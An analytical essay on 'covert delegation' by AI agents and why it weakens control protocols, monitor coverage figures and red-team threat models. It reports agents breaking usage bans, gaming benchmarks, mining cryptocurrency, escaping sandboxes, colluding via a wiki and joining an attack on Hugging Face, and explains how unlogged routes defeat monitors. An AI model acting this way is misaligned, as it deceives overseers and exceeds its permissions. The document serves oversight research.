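Remote attestation certifies which program produced an output. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

1. As the program loads, the environment computes a hash of its code, which serves as a fingerprint.
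2. The program runs on an input and produces an output. It may also use a secret input.
3. The program computes a hash of the public input and the output, and the environment signs a document containing both hashes.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published program and the stated input and output.

If everything matches, the verifier has confirmed that this program turned this input into this output. Jin and colleagues used the method to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter. In their tests, verification caught all 10 attempts to change the filter's code and all 200 attempts to alter either the signed document or the reply.

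The certificate does not cover everything that influenced the reply. The agent was the secret input, so the hash identified the filter's code but not the agent's. All calls to language models went to outside services. The published code specifies which services it calls, but Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust them. If one of those services had passed the question to another model, the signed document would have contained the same program hash and passed every check.

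The company could rule out some helpers by running the agent and its model entirely inside the environment, with published code that permits no network access. A valid attestation would certify that the running program included this restriction, and so would be strong evidence that no outside model contributed between input and output. The company would still have to trust the hardware's operator. It would also have to make sure that the agent could not exploit a flaw in the program to run its own commands, a risk that Jin and colleagues raise for their system.

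Even then, the attestation would cover only what happened inside the environment. If an earlier session had saved an outside model's month-end function in the company's code, the agent could read that function as part of its input, and the attestation would still be valid.

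## Evidence that agents use computation nobody recorded or allowed

Developers, government testers and outside researchers have reported several cases in which agents used computing power, outside models or each other's work without permission. In most of these cases, the agents' own logs recorded the activity, but nobody read them until something else raised an alarm. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against the effect, source and resource claims than against the record claim.

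### A ban noted and then broken

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on one GPU. The researchers paired four base models with seven benchmarks and ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 pairs. Agents could choose their own data and methods, but the rules prohibited training on the benchmark's test questions, tampering with the scoring, or submitting anything except their own trained version of the base model.

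Some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model to grade answers, so the researchers gave the agents a key to OpenAI's service. A note in the scoring script banned any other use of the key. One agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, had to improve a model's creative writing. About two and a half hours in, it noted that the ban ruled out generating training data with OpenAI's service, and switched to public datasets. Several training attempts then produced garbled text. After about seven hours, the agent considered having an OpenAI model write 200 to 500 examples and ran a script that called the service, and it did not mention the ban again.

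Rank and colleagues think the ban had probably dropped out of the model's context, the limited text it can work from at one time. This is plausible because the ban was in the scoring script, not in the rules that opened the task, and the context holds only 400,000 tokens. The model's runs at the default setting used about 960,000 on average, so earlier text may well have been missing by hour seven. Repeating the run with regular reminders of the ban would test this explanation, which is still a guess. Even if it is right and the agent broke the rule without deciding to, the outside model still did the work.

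The effect claim failed because nobody checked the request before it went out. The resource claim also failed, because the budget of ten GPU-hours doesn't count the computation on OpenAI's servers. The record and source claims hold for anyone who reads the whole trace, which contains the script and the name of the model it called.

They are less secure for the benchmark's automated judge, a second AI agent that read the code from each run. Its instructions were to look for training on benchmark data and for use of a forbidden model as the basis for the submission. They did not mention the ban on OpenAI's service, so a judge that followed them perfectly could have passed this run. The training data alone would not have shown whether the run broke that ban either. The rules allowed an agent to write training examples itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in another run, and a reader of the finished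 examples might be unable to tell which model had written them.

Another agent, running on Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train its base model, then submitted as its own work an assistant version that the base model's developers had already published. Such ready-made versions averaged 51.1% across the benchmarks, while the best agent's models averaged 23.2%. The source claim did not hold, because someone else had made the submitted model. The resource claim did not hold either, because official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours. But the agent had not handed a task to anyone, and it had written a comment in its script acknowledging what it was submitting.

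An audit of newly evaluated agents also flagged five of them a total of 23 times for contamination, which here means training on the benchmark's own questions. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. These flags belong in a separate category because an agent that trains on forbidden questions may still do all the computing itself, on its assigned GPU. The forbidden data was also in the code that the judge read, even in a case where Opus 4.6 had tried to disguise it, so overlooking it would have been an error of judgement. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

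### Computing power diverted or found elsewhere

An agent can also misuse computing power that its operator has already paid for. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source agent model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. During training, ROME ran code in sandboxes with restricted network access.

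Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining traffic. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. They then compared the times of the alerts with system data and training traces. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code, and the logs of those episodes contained the calls that had led to it.

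The model diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to a machine outside the company's network. It was not prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning with tools.

A total of GPU hours might not have revealed this failure of the resource claim, because the GPUs were already part of the training system and an hour of mining adds as much to the total as an hour of training. The developers would have needed to count hours by use. The effect claim also failed, because the model made a connection that nobody had approved. The developers could explain the alerts from the logs once they knew which episodes to read. No other model took part, so the source claim was not in question.

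Matching times alone would be weak evidence, because a training system runs code almost constantly. The link between the traffic and the model comes from the calls in the logs. *Let It Flow* doesn't report the number of episodes or the amount of GPU time lost, so the case shows that diversion can happen during training, but not on what scale.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a model used a computer outside both the test and the institute. The model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment, but a configuration error had made this impossible. It wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI could not have counted the computation on the outside service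 from its own machines.

AISI also used a language model to search the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for cheating, meaning any shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not reliably admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating. AISI was studying cheating in general, not just outside help, but the result is a reason not to rely on agents to disclose their helpers.

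### Agents that reused each other's work

In July 2026, AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks in 122 runs. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and ran the models without the developers' usual filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

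The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual network traffic leaving a test machine. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor watching the tests as they ran. The effect claim therefore failed for all 19 actions. AISI was still able to reconstruct what had happened from the transcripts.

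In one action directly relevant to delegation, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. The source claim failed for those later runs, because anyone who treated each run as one agent's work would have credited the later agents with something an earlier agent had done.

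AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules, and nobody had specifically told the agents not to act on outside websites. But in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

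People outside the company found another case. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites, most of them on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents apparently had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read pages but not write to them. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that, from mid-June 2026, agents that got a question early sometimes posted the answer, and agents that got the same question later used it.

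The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is good but indirect. About 98.5% of the agents' edits on the main wiki came from addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, many agents used names that referred to OpenAI, and the four researchers also recorded visits from OpenAI addresses. The researchers concluded that OpenAI was probably running the agents internally. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully because it had not seen the report before publication.

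The researchers report that the effect claim failed because the agents wrote where they should only have read, and the source claim failed because they submitted answers that other agents had found. The record claim is harder to assess. The researchers could read the agents' posts, except for a few deleted pages that nobody can now recover, but not the agents' reasoning, which only the operator would have. Their best guess is that OpenAI staff discovered the activity, because it fell sharply soon afterwards.

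Greenblatt (2026) describes a separate incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared and divided work, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Both the source claim and the resource claim were false in this case, because an agent's result could draw on the work and computing power of many others.

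### Transcripts that a search missed

Complete logs are of little use if the operator does not know which ones to read. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor the partner that built the tests had known about the error until the week before.

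Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more tests with internet access that the search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

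Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The effect claim failed in all four incidents because a path that the operator believed was closed was open. The transcripts existed, so the later problem was choosing which ones to search. An operator's statement that "we searched our logs and found nothing else" covers only the logs that were searched, and the first search shows how easily a relevant set can be left out.

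The second search was far broader, but it depended on Claude's judgement. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A search can therefore include a transcript and still misclassify it.

Some of Anthropic's findings are more reassuring. Each incident involved one agent working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to hide evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal tests of unreleased models. The review found no case of a model breaking out in tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software. Anthropic has also added a program that, when it recognises an attempt to escape a test, blocks the tool call before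 it runs.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident began. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

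In October 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. That estimate is already out of date. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review covered the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it in the meantime. By late August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

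### How close the cases come to covert delegation

Most of the cases are not covert delegation, because the agent disclosed the help or the monitor's record showed it, and several involve no delegation.

| Case | Did another model or agent contribute? | Did the operator's logs contain it? | Covert delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service used in *PostTrainBench* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ready-made model submitted in *PostTrainBench* | Yes, before the run | Yes, with an admission | No |
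| GPUs diverted in ROME's training | No | Yes | No |
| Program run on an outside service at AISI | No | Yes | No |
| Accounts and files reused at AISI | Yes | Yes, but no monitor was reading | Borderline |
| Answers shared on the wiki | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agents sharing work before the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes, but no monitor was reading | Borderline |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Yes | No |

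Whether the two borderline cases count as unrecorded computation depends on what counts as the monitor's record. Investigators could later read logs of what the agents had done, but no monitor was receiving those logs at the time. An operator who had to approve an agent's result that day would have known no more than if the logs had not existed. These cases are strong evidence that agents will share work without permission, but much weaker evidence that they can do so undetected when a monitor is reading everything. OpenAI's own re-examination suggests that its monitors would have detected the sharing.

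The wiki is the only case in which the operator's logs might have lacked the exchange, and only OpenAI can check. A record outside the operator's systems revealed it, as one would expect with covert delegation. In ROME's training and at AISI, a separate security system also gave the first warning, but the agents' logs then confirmed it.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judges that agents inside AI companies at that time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR does not report finding one.

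### Why the cases give no rate

Estimating how often hidden help occurs from the number of cases reviewers find requires knowing what share of cases they detect. If hidden help occurs in a share p of runs and reviewers detect a share d of those, they will find about n × p × d cases in n runs. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The true rate for those runs is 8% if its reviewers detected every case, but 16% if they detected only half.

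For covert delegation, d is close to zero when the reviewer has only the operator's logs, because those logs do not record it. Finding no cases is then compatible with almost any value of p. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore poor evidence that covert delegation is rare, and no evidence that it is common.

The runs are not independent either. AISI's 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents built on what it had left behind. Agents also influenced each other in the largest case. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 found one another. That is about 6% or less, but agents joined because others had already set up a place to meet, so the share might have been zero without the first few agents or much higher after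 a few more days.

Even the facts of that case rest partly on the judgement of an AI model. According to Mother Jones, the outside investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the records. People could not have read them all in the time available. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected one.

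The test conditions were also unusual. Several tests gave agents extremely hard or impossible tasks, asked them to hack something, and ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later tested how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. A company that asks an agent to repair its payments service therefore cannot use 8%, or any other figure from these tests, as the chance that the agent will seek outside help. *PostTrainBench* is closer to that situation, since its agents had ordinary technical work and no instruction to attack anything, but its account of the banned call to OpenAI's service describes a single run.

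## Does covert delegation defeat the three protocols?

A company deciding whether to run the payments repair under a control protocol needs a different figure, namely how often the protocol would let a harmful patch through. Someone has to measure this in advance, on runs set up for the purpose. Covert delegation does not automatically make a protocol fail, but it can make the measured figure wrong while the company's records look normal. The argument has four steps:

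1. Researchers estimate a protocol's safety from tests in which all the work happens inside the boundary.
2. In use, some work can happen outside the boundary and leave no record.
3. That work can change the author's skill, the monitor's evidence or the independence of repeated answers, and the estimate depends on all of these.
4. The estimate may therefore not hold in use.

This does not show that any protocol is unsafe. An outside helper might make no difference, or might write plainer code that is easier for the trusted model to check. But an operator who wants to keep relying on the estimate has to reject one of the first three steps, and there is a serious objection to each.

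### Tests against a stronger adversary

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI test the monitors that review their internal agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. The companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitors flag them.

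In a test with synthetic attacks, the monitor always receives a transcript that contains the harmful action. The test therefore measures how well the monitor judges complete transcripts, not how often real transcripts are missing or lack the decisive step. The published results are incomplete even as a measure of judgement. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the attacks, but not how many flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flagged 80% and the filters discarded a quarter of those, a reviewer would see only 60%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI asks both companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, and notes that detection rates are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble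 real ones.

Testers could allow for outside help by testing the protocol against a stronger attacker than the model they plan to use, either by having experts write the attacks or by using a more capable model. If the protocol catches 80% of these attacks, help that only raises the untrusted model to that attacker's level should not push the catch rate below 80%.

They would have to be generous, because a little advice can help a lot. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that a small model, Haiku, scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, and 41.2% when it could consult the larger model Opus. Opus typically wrote a plan of only 400 to 700 tokens and did none of the work. This help was open, since the developer declares the adviser in the request and the bill lists its tokens separately.

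Sonnet, which is between the two models in capability, gained much less from Opus's advice, improving by 2.7 percentage points on a set of programming tasks. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that advice helps less when the adviser is only slightly better. An untrusted model is often the strongest its operator has, so there may be no stronger model to advise it. It could still gain from many extra attempts or from a specialist model.

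Granting the attacker extra skill accounts well for any skill that covert delegation adds, but it doesn't model a step missing from the monitor's record or five supposedly separate answers coming from one hidden source. A protocol that does well against a brilliant attacker whose whole run the monitor reads might therefore do badly against a mediocre one whose decisive step is missing from the log.

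### Closing the outside paths

The argument fails at its second step if no work can happen outside the boundary. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models' hacking abilities to use a sealed environment by default. The environment should connect only to the model, with the access keys stored elsewhere, and someone should verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, the testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

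This may be enough for a narrow job like the payments repair, which needs only the company's code, its tests and a model. If the environment is sealed and the company logs everything inside it, no undeclared model can contribute during the run, so covert delegation gives no reason to doubt the estimate.

Isolation can fail, however. Anthropic introduced these practices after realising that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its later review of internal tests found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. Some evaluations also need the internet. For these, Anthropic plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope, which makes safety depend on a monitor again.

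Work can also go unrecorded inside a company's own systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's document of that name, describes an employee whose AI use nobody logged. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. These sub-agents were also unmonitored, and blocking internet access would not have changed that. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how the company found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

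More reassuringly, METR judged that in early 2026 agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. However, METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. Covert delegation also requires much less than a rogue deployment, because one reply from an outside model may be enough and nothing has to keep running afterwards.

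### Checking the work whoever wrote it

The objection to the third step is that the monitor still checks the final patch, and a faulty function is faulty whoever wrote it.

This is correct for work that someone can check completely. Tomašev and colleagues say that tasks such as mathematical proofs and formal code verification allow "trustless" delegation, in which the client does not need to trust the worker. They recommend dividing a task until each part matches an available check, such as a proof or an automated test, before delegating it. The calendar test for the month-end function could cover all of the roughly 36,500 dates in the next hundred years, and an outside helper would not affect its result.

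Most work is harder to check. Tomašev and colleagues say that open-ended research, for example, requires either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. They also distinguish checking the outcome from monitoring the process, and consider monitoring essential for long or critical tasks and for tasks where the method matters as much as the result. In the payments repair, the company can check the dates by looking at the outcome, but it can't tell from the patch whether the billing code left the company.

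Covert delegation can also lower the detection rate of a monitor that misses some faults, because that rate depends on the ability of whoever wrote the work. Suppose the trusted model reads every line of the patch and catches 80% of the faults that the untrusted model can hide alone, but only 50% of those it can hide with help. The company still has a check when the untrusted model gets help, but it would overestimate that check by relying on the 80% figure.

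The objection therefore succeeds where the harm is in the output and the check works equally well against any author. David and colleagues make a related distinction between two layers of defence. In the first, software interprets what a request contains and what it might be for. They offer no guarantee for this layer and no figures on how well it works. The second applies fixed rules to each effect, and their theorem covers only this layer. A trusted model's suspicion score resembles the first layer. Outside help might make a harmful request look ordinary, but it cannot turn a forbidden address into a permitted one if the request passes through the monitor. A company can rely less on the suspicion score by replacing some judgements with fixed rules, though these will also block some legitimate work.

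### What each protocol depends on

The protocols do not depend equally on the four claims. The table lists what can go wrong in each when one claim is false.

| False claim | Trusted monitoring | Trusted editing | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The harm happens before anyone acts on the score | The original takes effect as well as the edited version | A rejected version has already had effects |
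| Record | The score reflects only part of the evidence | The editor misses the purpose of the work or a reason for suspicion | The comparison omits a relevant difference |
| Source | The detection rate comes from tests of a different author | Little, if the editor replaces the suspicious work entirely | The answers come from several models, or from one shared helper |
| Resource | The author had more ability than the tests allowed for | The work is too hard for the editor to understand | Some answers had far more computing behind them than others |

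Trusted monitoring depends most on the record and on the gap in skill between author and checker. Suppose the company's agents submit 1,000 patches a month and its engineers have time to review 20. The company catches a harmful patch only if the trusted model ranks it among the 20 most suspicious and an engineer then recognises the harm. With better help, the untrusted model might write a harmful patch that ranks 200th, even though the trusted model works exactly as it did in the tests. Human review does not make up for a missing record, because the engineer reads the same record as the trusted model.

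The estimate also depends on which two models the testers paired. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. An operator can therefore choose a trusted model unlike the untrusted one. But if an undeclared model wrote the patch, the operator might unknowingly have paired it with a similar trusted model that makes the same mistakes.

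Trusted editing depends less on who produced the work. If the trusted model discards the month-end function and writes its own, it no longer matters who wrote the original. The editor must understand what the function is for and be able to write a good replacement, which is easy enough in this case. With a complicated change to how the service reconciles accounts, the editor might leave the parts it cannot follow unchanged, including any fault hidden in them. It could write something simpler instead, but the company would then lose much of the benefit of using the stronger model.

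Editing also has the same weakness as monitoring if the trusted model edits only the patches it finds suspicious, because a patch with a low suspicion score goes through unchanged. The company could have the trusted model rewrite every patch, which would make the final code largely the trusted model's work. Neither approach protects against harm done before the edit, such as a leak of the billing module.

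### Repeated answers that are not independent

Resampling treats repeated answers as separate draws from one known source. Suppose each version of a step has a 20% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and the monitor always prefers a harmless version if there is one. With five versions, harm occurs only if all five are harmful:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

Now suppose that in one step out of ten, all five versions rely on the same hidden helper, so either all are harmful or none is. The chance of harm becomes

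0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0203

This is about 63 times as high, although each version is still harmful 20% of the time. An operator who examined the versions one at a time would find nothing unusual.

Independence can fail without any hidden helper. A model that produces harmful versions 20% of the time might produce them at random in every step, or it might make every version harmful in one step out of five. In the second case, drawing five versions of a step is no safer than drawing one, and the chance of harm is again 20%.

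*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in honest mistakes that models made on rough numerical estimates. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around its average for that question, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. But that average could be wrong, and drawing more answers does not correct it. Using different models helped little because their average errors on the same questions had a mean correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 by measures less affected by extreme values. Combining 15 models would have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87, if their errors had been independent, but in the test it did not reduce the bias at all.

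*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much the same in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.771. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent sources. If k sources have errors of equal size with correlation r between each pair, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

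independent sources would. For three models with r = 0.771, the result is about 1.2. For three human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, it is between 1.9 and 2.5.

These are errors in estimates and forecasts, and deliberate harm may follow a different pattern. A model working against its operators could choose to act the same way in every version, or in only one. The results still show that an operator should measure independence instead of assuming it, even when the source claim is true. If the source claim is false, the operator may be measuring the wrong models.

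Resampling can also increase exposure if the agent runs tools to produce each version. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of sending the billing code to an outside service on each attempt. Over five attempts, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The protocol compares the versions only after the tools have run, so the comparison can't prevent this.

### Why average coverage is a poor measure

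Coverage is the share of an agent's activity that reaches the monitor. Operators may hope that high coverage leaves little room for covert delegation, which seems plausible because higher coverage means a smaller share of activity goes unmonitored.

Let c be the coverage, p the chance that the monitor catches a harmful act that reaches it, and n the number of harmful acts. If the acts fall at random across the agent's activity, each reaches the monitor and is caught with probability cp. Each therefore escapes with probability 1 − cp, and if the acts are independent, the chance that all of them escape is

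(1 − cp)ⁿ

With c = 0.95, p = 0.8 and n = 5, this is 0.24⁵, or about 0.0008. Full coverage would lower it only to 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, so covering the last 5% hardly seems worthwhile.

If all five acts fall in the uncovered 5%, the chance that they all escape detection is 1, even though coverage is still 95% and the monitor is as good as before. The formula gave the wrong answer because it only holds if harmful acts are spread out like ordinary ones, which an adversary has every reason to avoid.

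In network security, the missing quantity is called the prefix visibility ratio. *Prefix Visibility Ratio* (Naït-Abdesselam, Lahlou and colleagues, 2026) studies carpet bombing, an attack that floods a network by spreading traffic over many of its addresses. Let U be the active addresses, O those the defender can observe in detail, and A those under attack. Monitoring coverage is |O| / |U|. The prefix visibility ratio is |A ∩ O| / |A|, the share of attacked addresses the defender can observe. Two attacks on the same network can have very different ratios, because the attacker chooses A.

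For an agent, the corresponding figure is v, the share of harmful acts that reach the monitor. If each act reaches it independently with probability v, the chance that all n escape detection is (1 − vp)ⁿ. With p = 0.8 and five acts, this is 7.8% when v is one half and 42% when v is one fifth. Coverage does not appear in the formula. An operator can calculate coverage from a complete list of the agent's activity, but calculating v requires knowing about the harmful acts that the monitor missed.

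Carpet bombing leaves other evidence because it works by volume, which shows up in total traffic at the network's gateway. The detector that Naït-Abdesselam and colleagues built estimates how much of the attack it can observe. When that share is low, it relies more on gateway traffic and does not treat missing data as a sign of safety. In simulations where it could observe at most 10% of the attacked addresses in detail, it still detected 92% of attacks. A company could also watch its total network traffic, but one short request to an outside model would barely change it.

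Average coverage matters more if the agent cannot predict where the gaps are. *The Price of Covertness* (2026) analyses a vehicle trying to pass through an area undetected. The defender draws a sensor layout at random and keeps it secret throughout the encounter. The vehicle knows the probability of each layout but not which one it faces, so it has to plan against the average.

How often the defender draws a new layout also matters. Suppose an agent could cause harm through any of 20 routes and uses the same one for all five acts. The monitor again catches 80% of the acts that reach it.

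| How the company leaves 5% uncovered | Chance that all five acts escape |
|---|---|
| It skips each act with a 5% chance, decided afresh every time | 0.08% |
| It leaves one route unmonitored, chosen secretly at random for each run | 5.0% |
| It always leaves the same route unmonitored, and the agent uses that route | 100% |

In the second row, there is a 5% chance that the agent picked the unmonitored route, in which case all five acts go unmonitored. Random selection helps only with activity that the company could monitor. Sampling from the log cannot catch acts on an unlogged path, however large the sample.

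Real monitoring systems cover some kinds of activity less than others. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of Anthropic's two monitors for internal use read 25% of the tool calls that it classed as impactful from common coding-agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If this monitor caught 80% of the harmful acts it read, it would miss all of five harmful acts with a probability of 33% in the first group and 99.2% in the second. These are not estimates for the whole system, because the other monitor also read some of this traffic. The figures describe mid-July 2026, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They are now out of date, since Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

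The formula's other assumption, that the monitor's mistakes are independent, can be false even when harmful acts are randomly distributed. If all five acts are of the same kind, and the monitor either always or never recognises that kind, it is hardly more likely to catch at least one of the five than to catch a single act. With the original figures, the chance that all five escape detection rises from 0.08% to about 20%.

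The worst case is a better guide than the average when defending against an adversary. *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (2026) takes this approach, placing monitors in a network where they minimise the greatest disruption an attacker could cause. In the payments repair, the company would look for the least-monitored route by which code could leave the company or reach the live server. If the agent can reach an outside model by an unlogged route, coverage on that route is zero, even if the company reads every line of every patch.

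## How red-team threat models should change

In tests of control protocols, a red team plays the adversary and tries to cause harm without the monitor catching it. The team has to find the least-monitored route before the company can close it. It works from a threat model, a description of what the adversary wants, knows and can do, and of what the testers assume to be true. If the threat model leaves out covert delegation, the team will probably test the monitor on complete records and report a figure that holds only when the records are complete.

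### What a threat model contains

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give advice to researchers who defend machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers, against inputs designed to fool them. They expect a threat model to describe three things about the adversary:

- **Goals.** These define a successful attack. For a malware detector, passing off a malicious program as harmless counts as success, but the reverse error may not matter.
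- **Capabilities.** These need limits, such as how far the attacker may alter an image. An attacker without limits could rewrite the classifier itself, and no defence would survive that.
- **Knowledge.** The defender should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A small secret is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

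The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines a threat as an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset, and describes the agent by attributes such as expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. It also has the developer list assumptions about the environment in which the product will run, for instance that nobody will connect it to an untrusted network. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true and do not test them. If one is false in the real environment, the product may not provide all of its security functions. The standard therefore allows assumptions only about the environment, not about the product's own behaviour.

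A company can draw the line between product and environment in different places. If it defines the product as the trusted model and a threshold for human review, the logging software is part of the environment, and evaluators may assume that it records everything. If the product includes the logging software, evaluators have to test it. The wider definition is better for an untrusted model, because the model works inside the same environment as the logging software and may be able to change it.

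Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* offers four questions for writing a threat model: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Teaching material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison puts trust boundaries under the first question, along with the system's users, components and resources. Shostack (2024) advises teams in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* to state their perspective, because one team may work on a mobile app and another on the server behind it. The same division is likely in AI control. The people who test the trusted model may assume that the network team has closed the outside paths, while the network team assumes that the trusted model will detect any misuse.

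### How an unstated assumption makes a result look broader

Suppose a red team writes 100 harmful patches for the payments service and gives each to the trusted model with a complete record of the run. The model flags 80. Like the companies' tests with synthetic attacks, this result measures only how well the monitor judges complete records. Because every record in the test was complete, it is easy to leave that condition out of the summary. A manager who reads "the protocol catches 80% of harmful patches" will then apply the figure to runs whose records may be incomplete.

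If a quarter of harmful runs lacked the decisive step, and the model flagged only 10% of those, the catch rate in use would be

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 62.5%

The team made no mistake in its test. Its result just covered fewer cases than the summary did.

The rules of a test can also hide the assumption. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers should stay within a defence's stated threat model. If a defence is meant to resist only small changes by one measure, an attack that uses another measure may show that the defence has limited use, but does not break it. A red team told to use only the company's own tools will therefore never report an unlogged path, whether or not one exists. Once the company writes the assumption down, readers can see this limit, and anyone who finds an unlogged path has refuted a specific claim.

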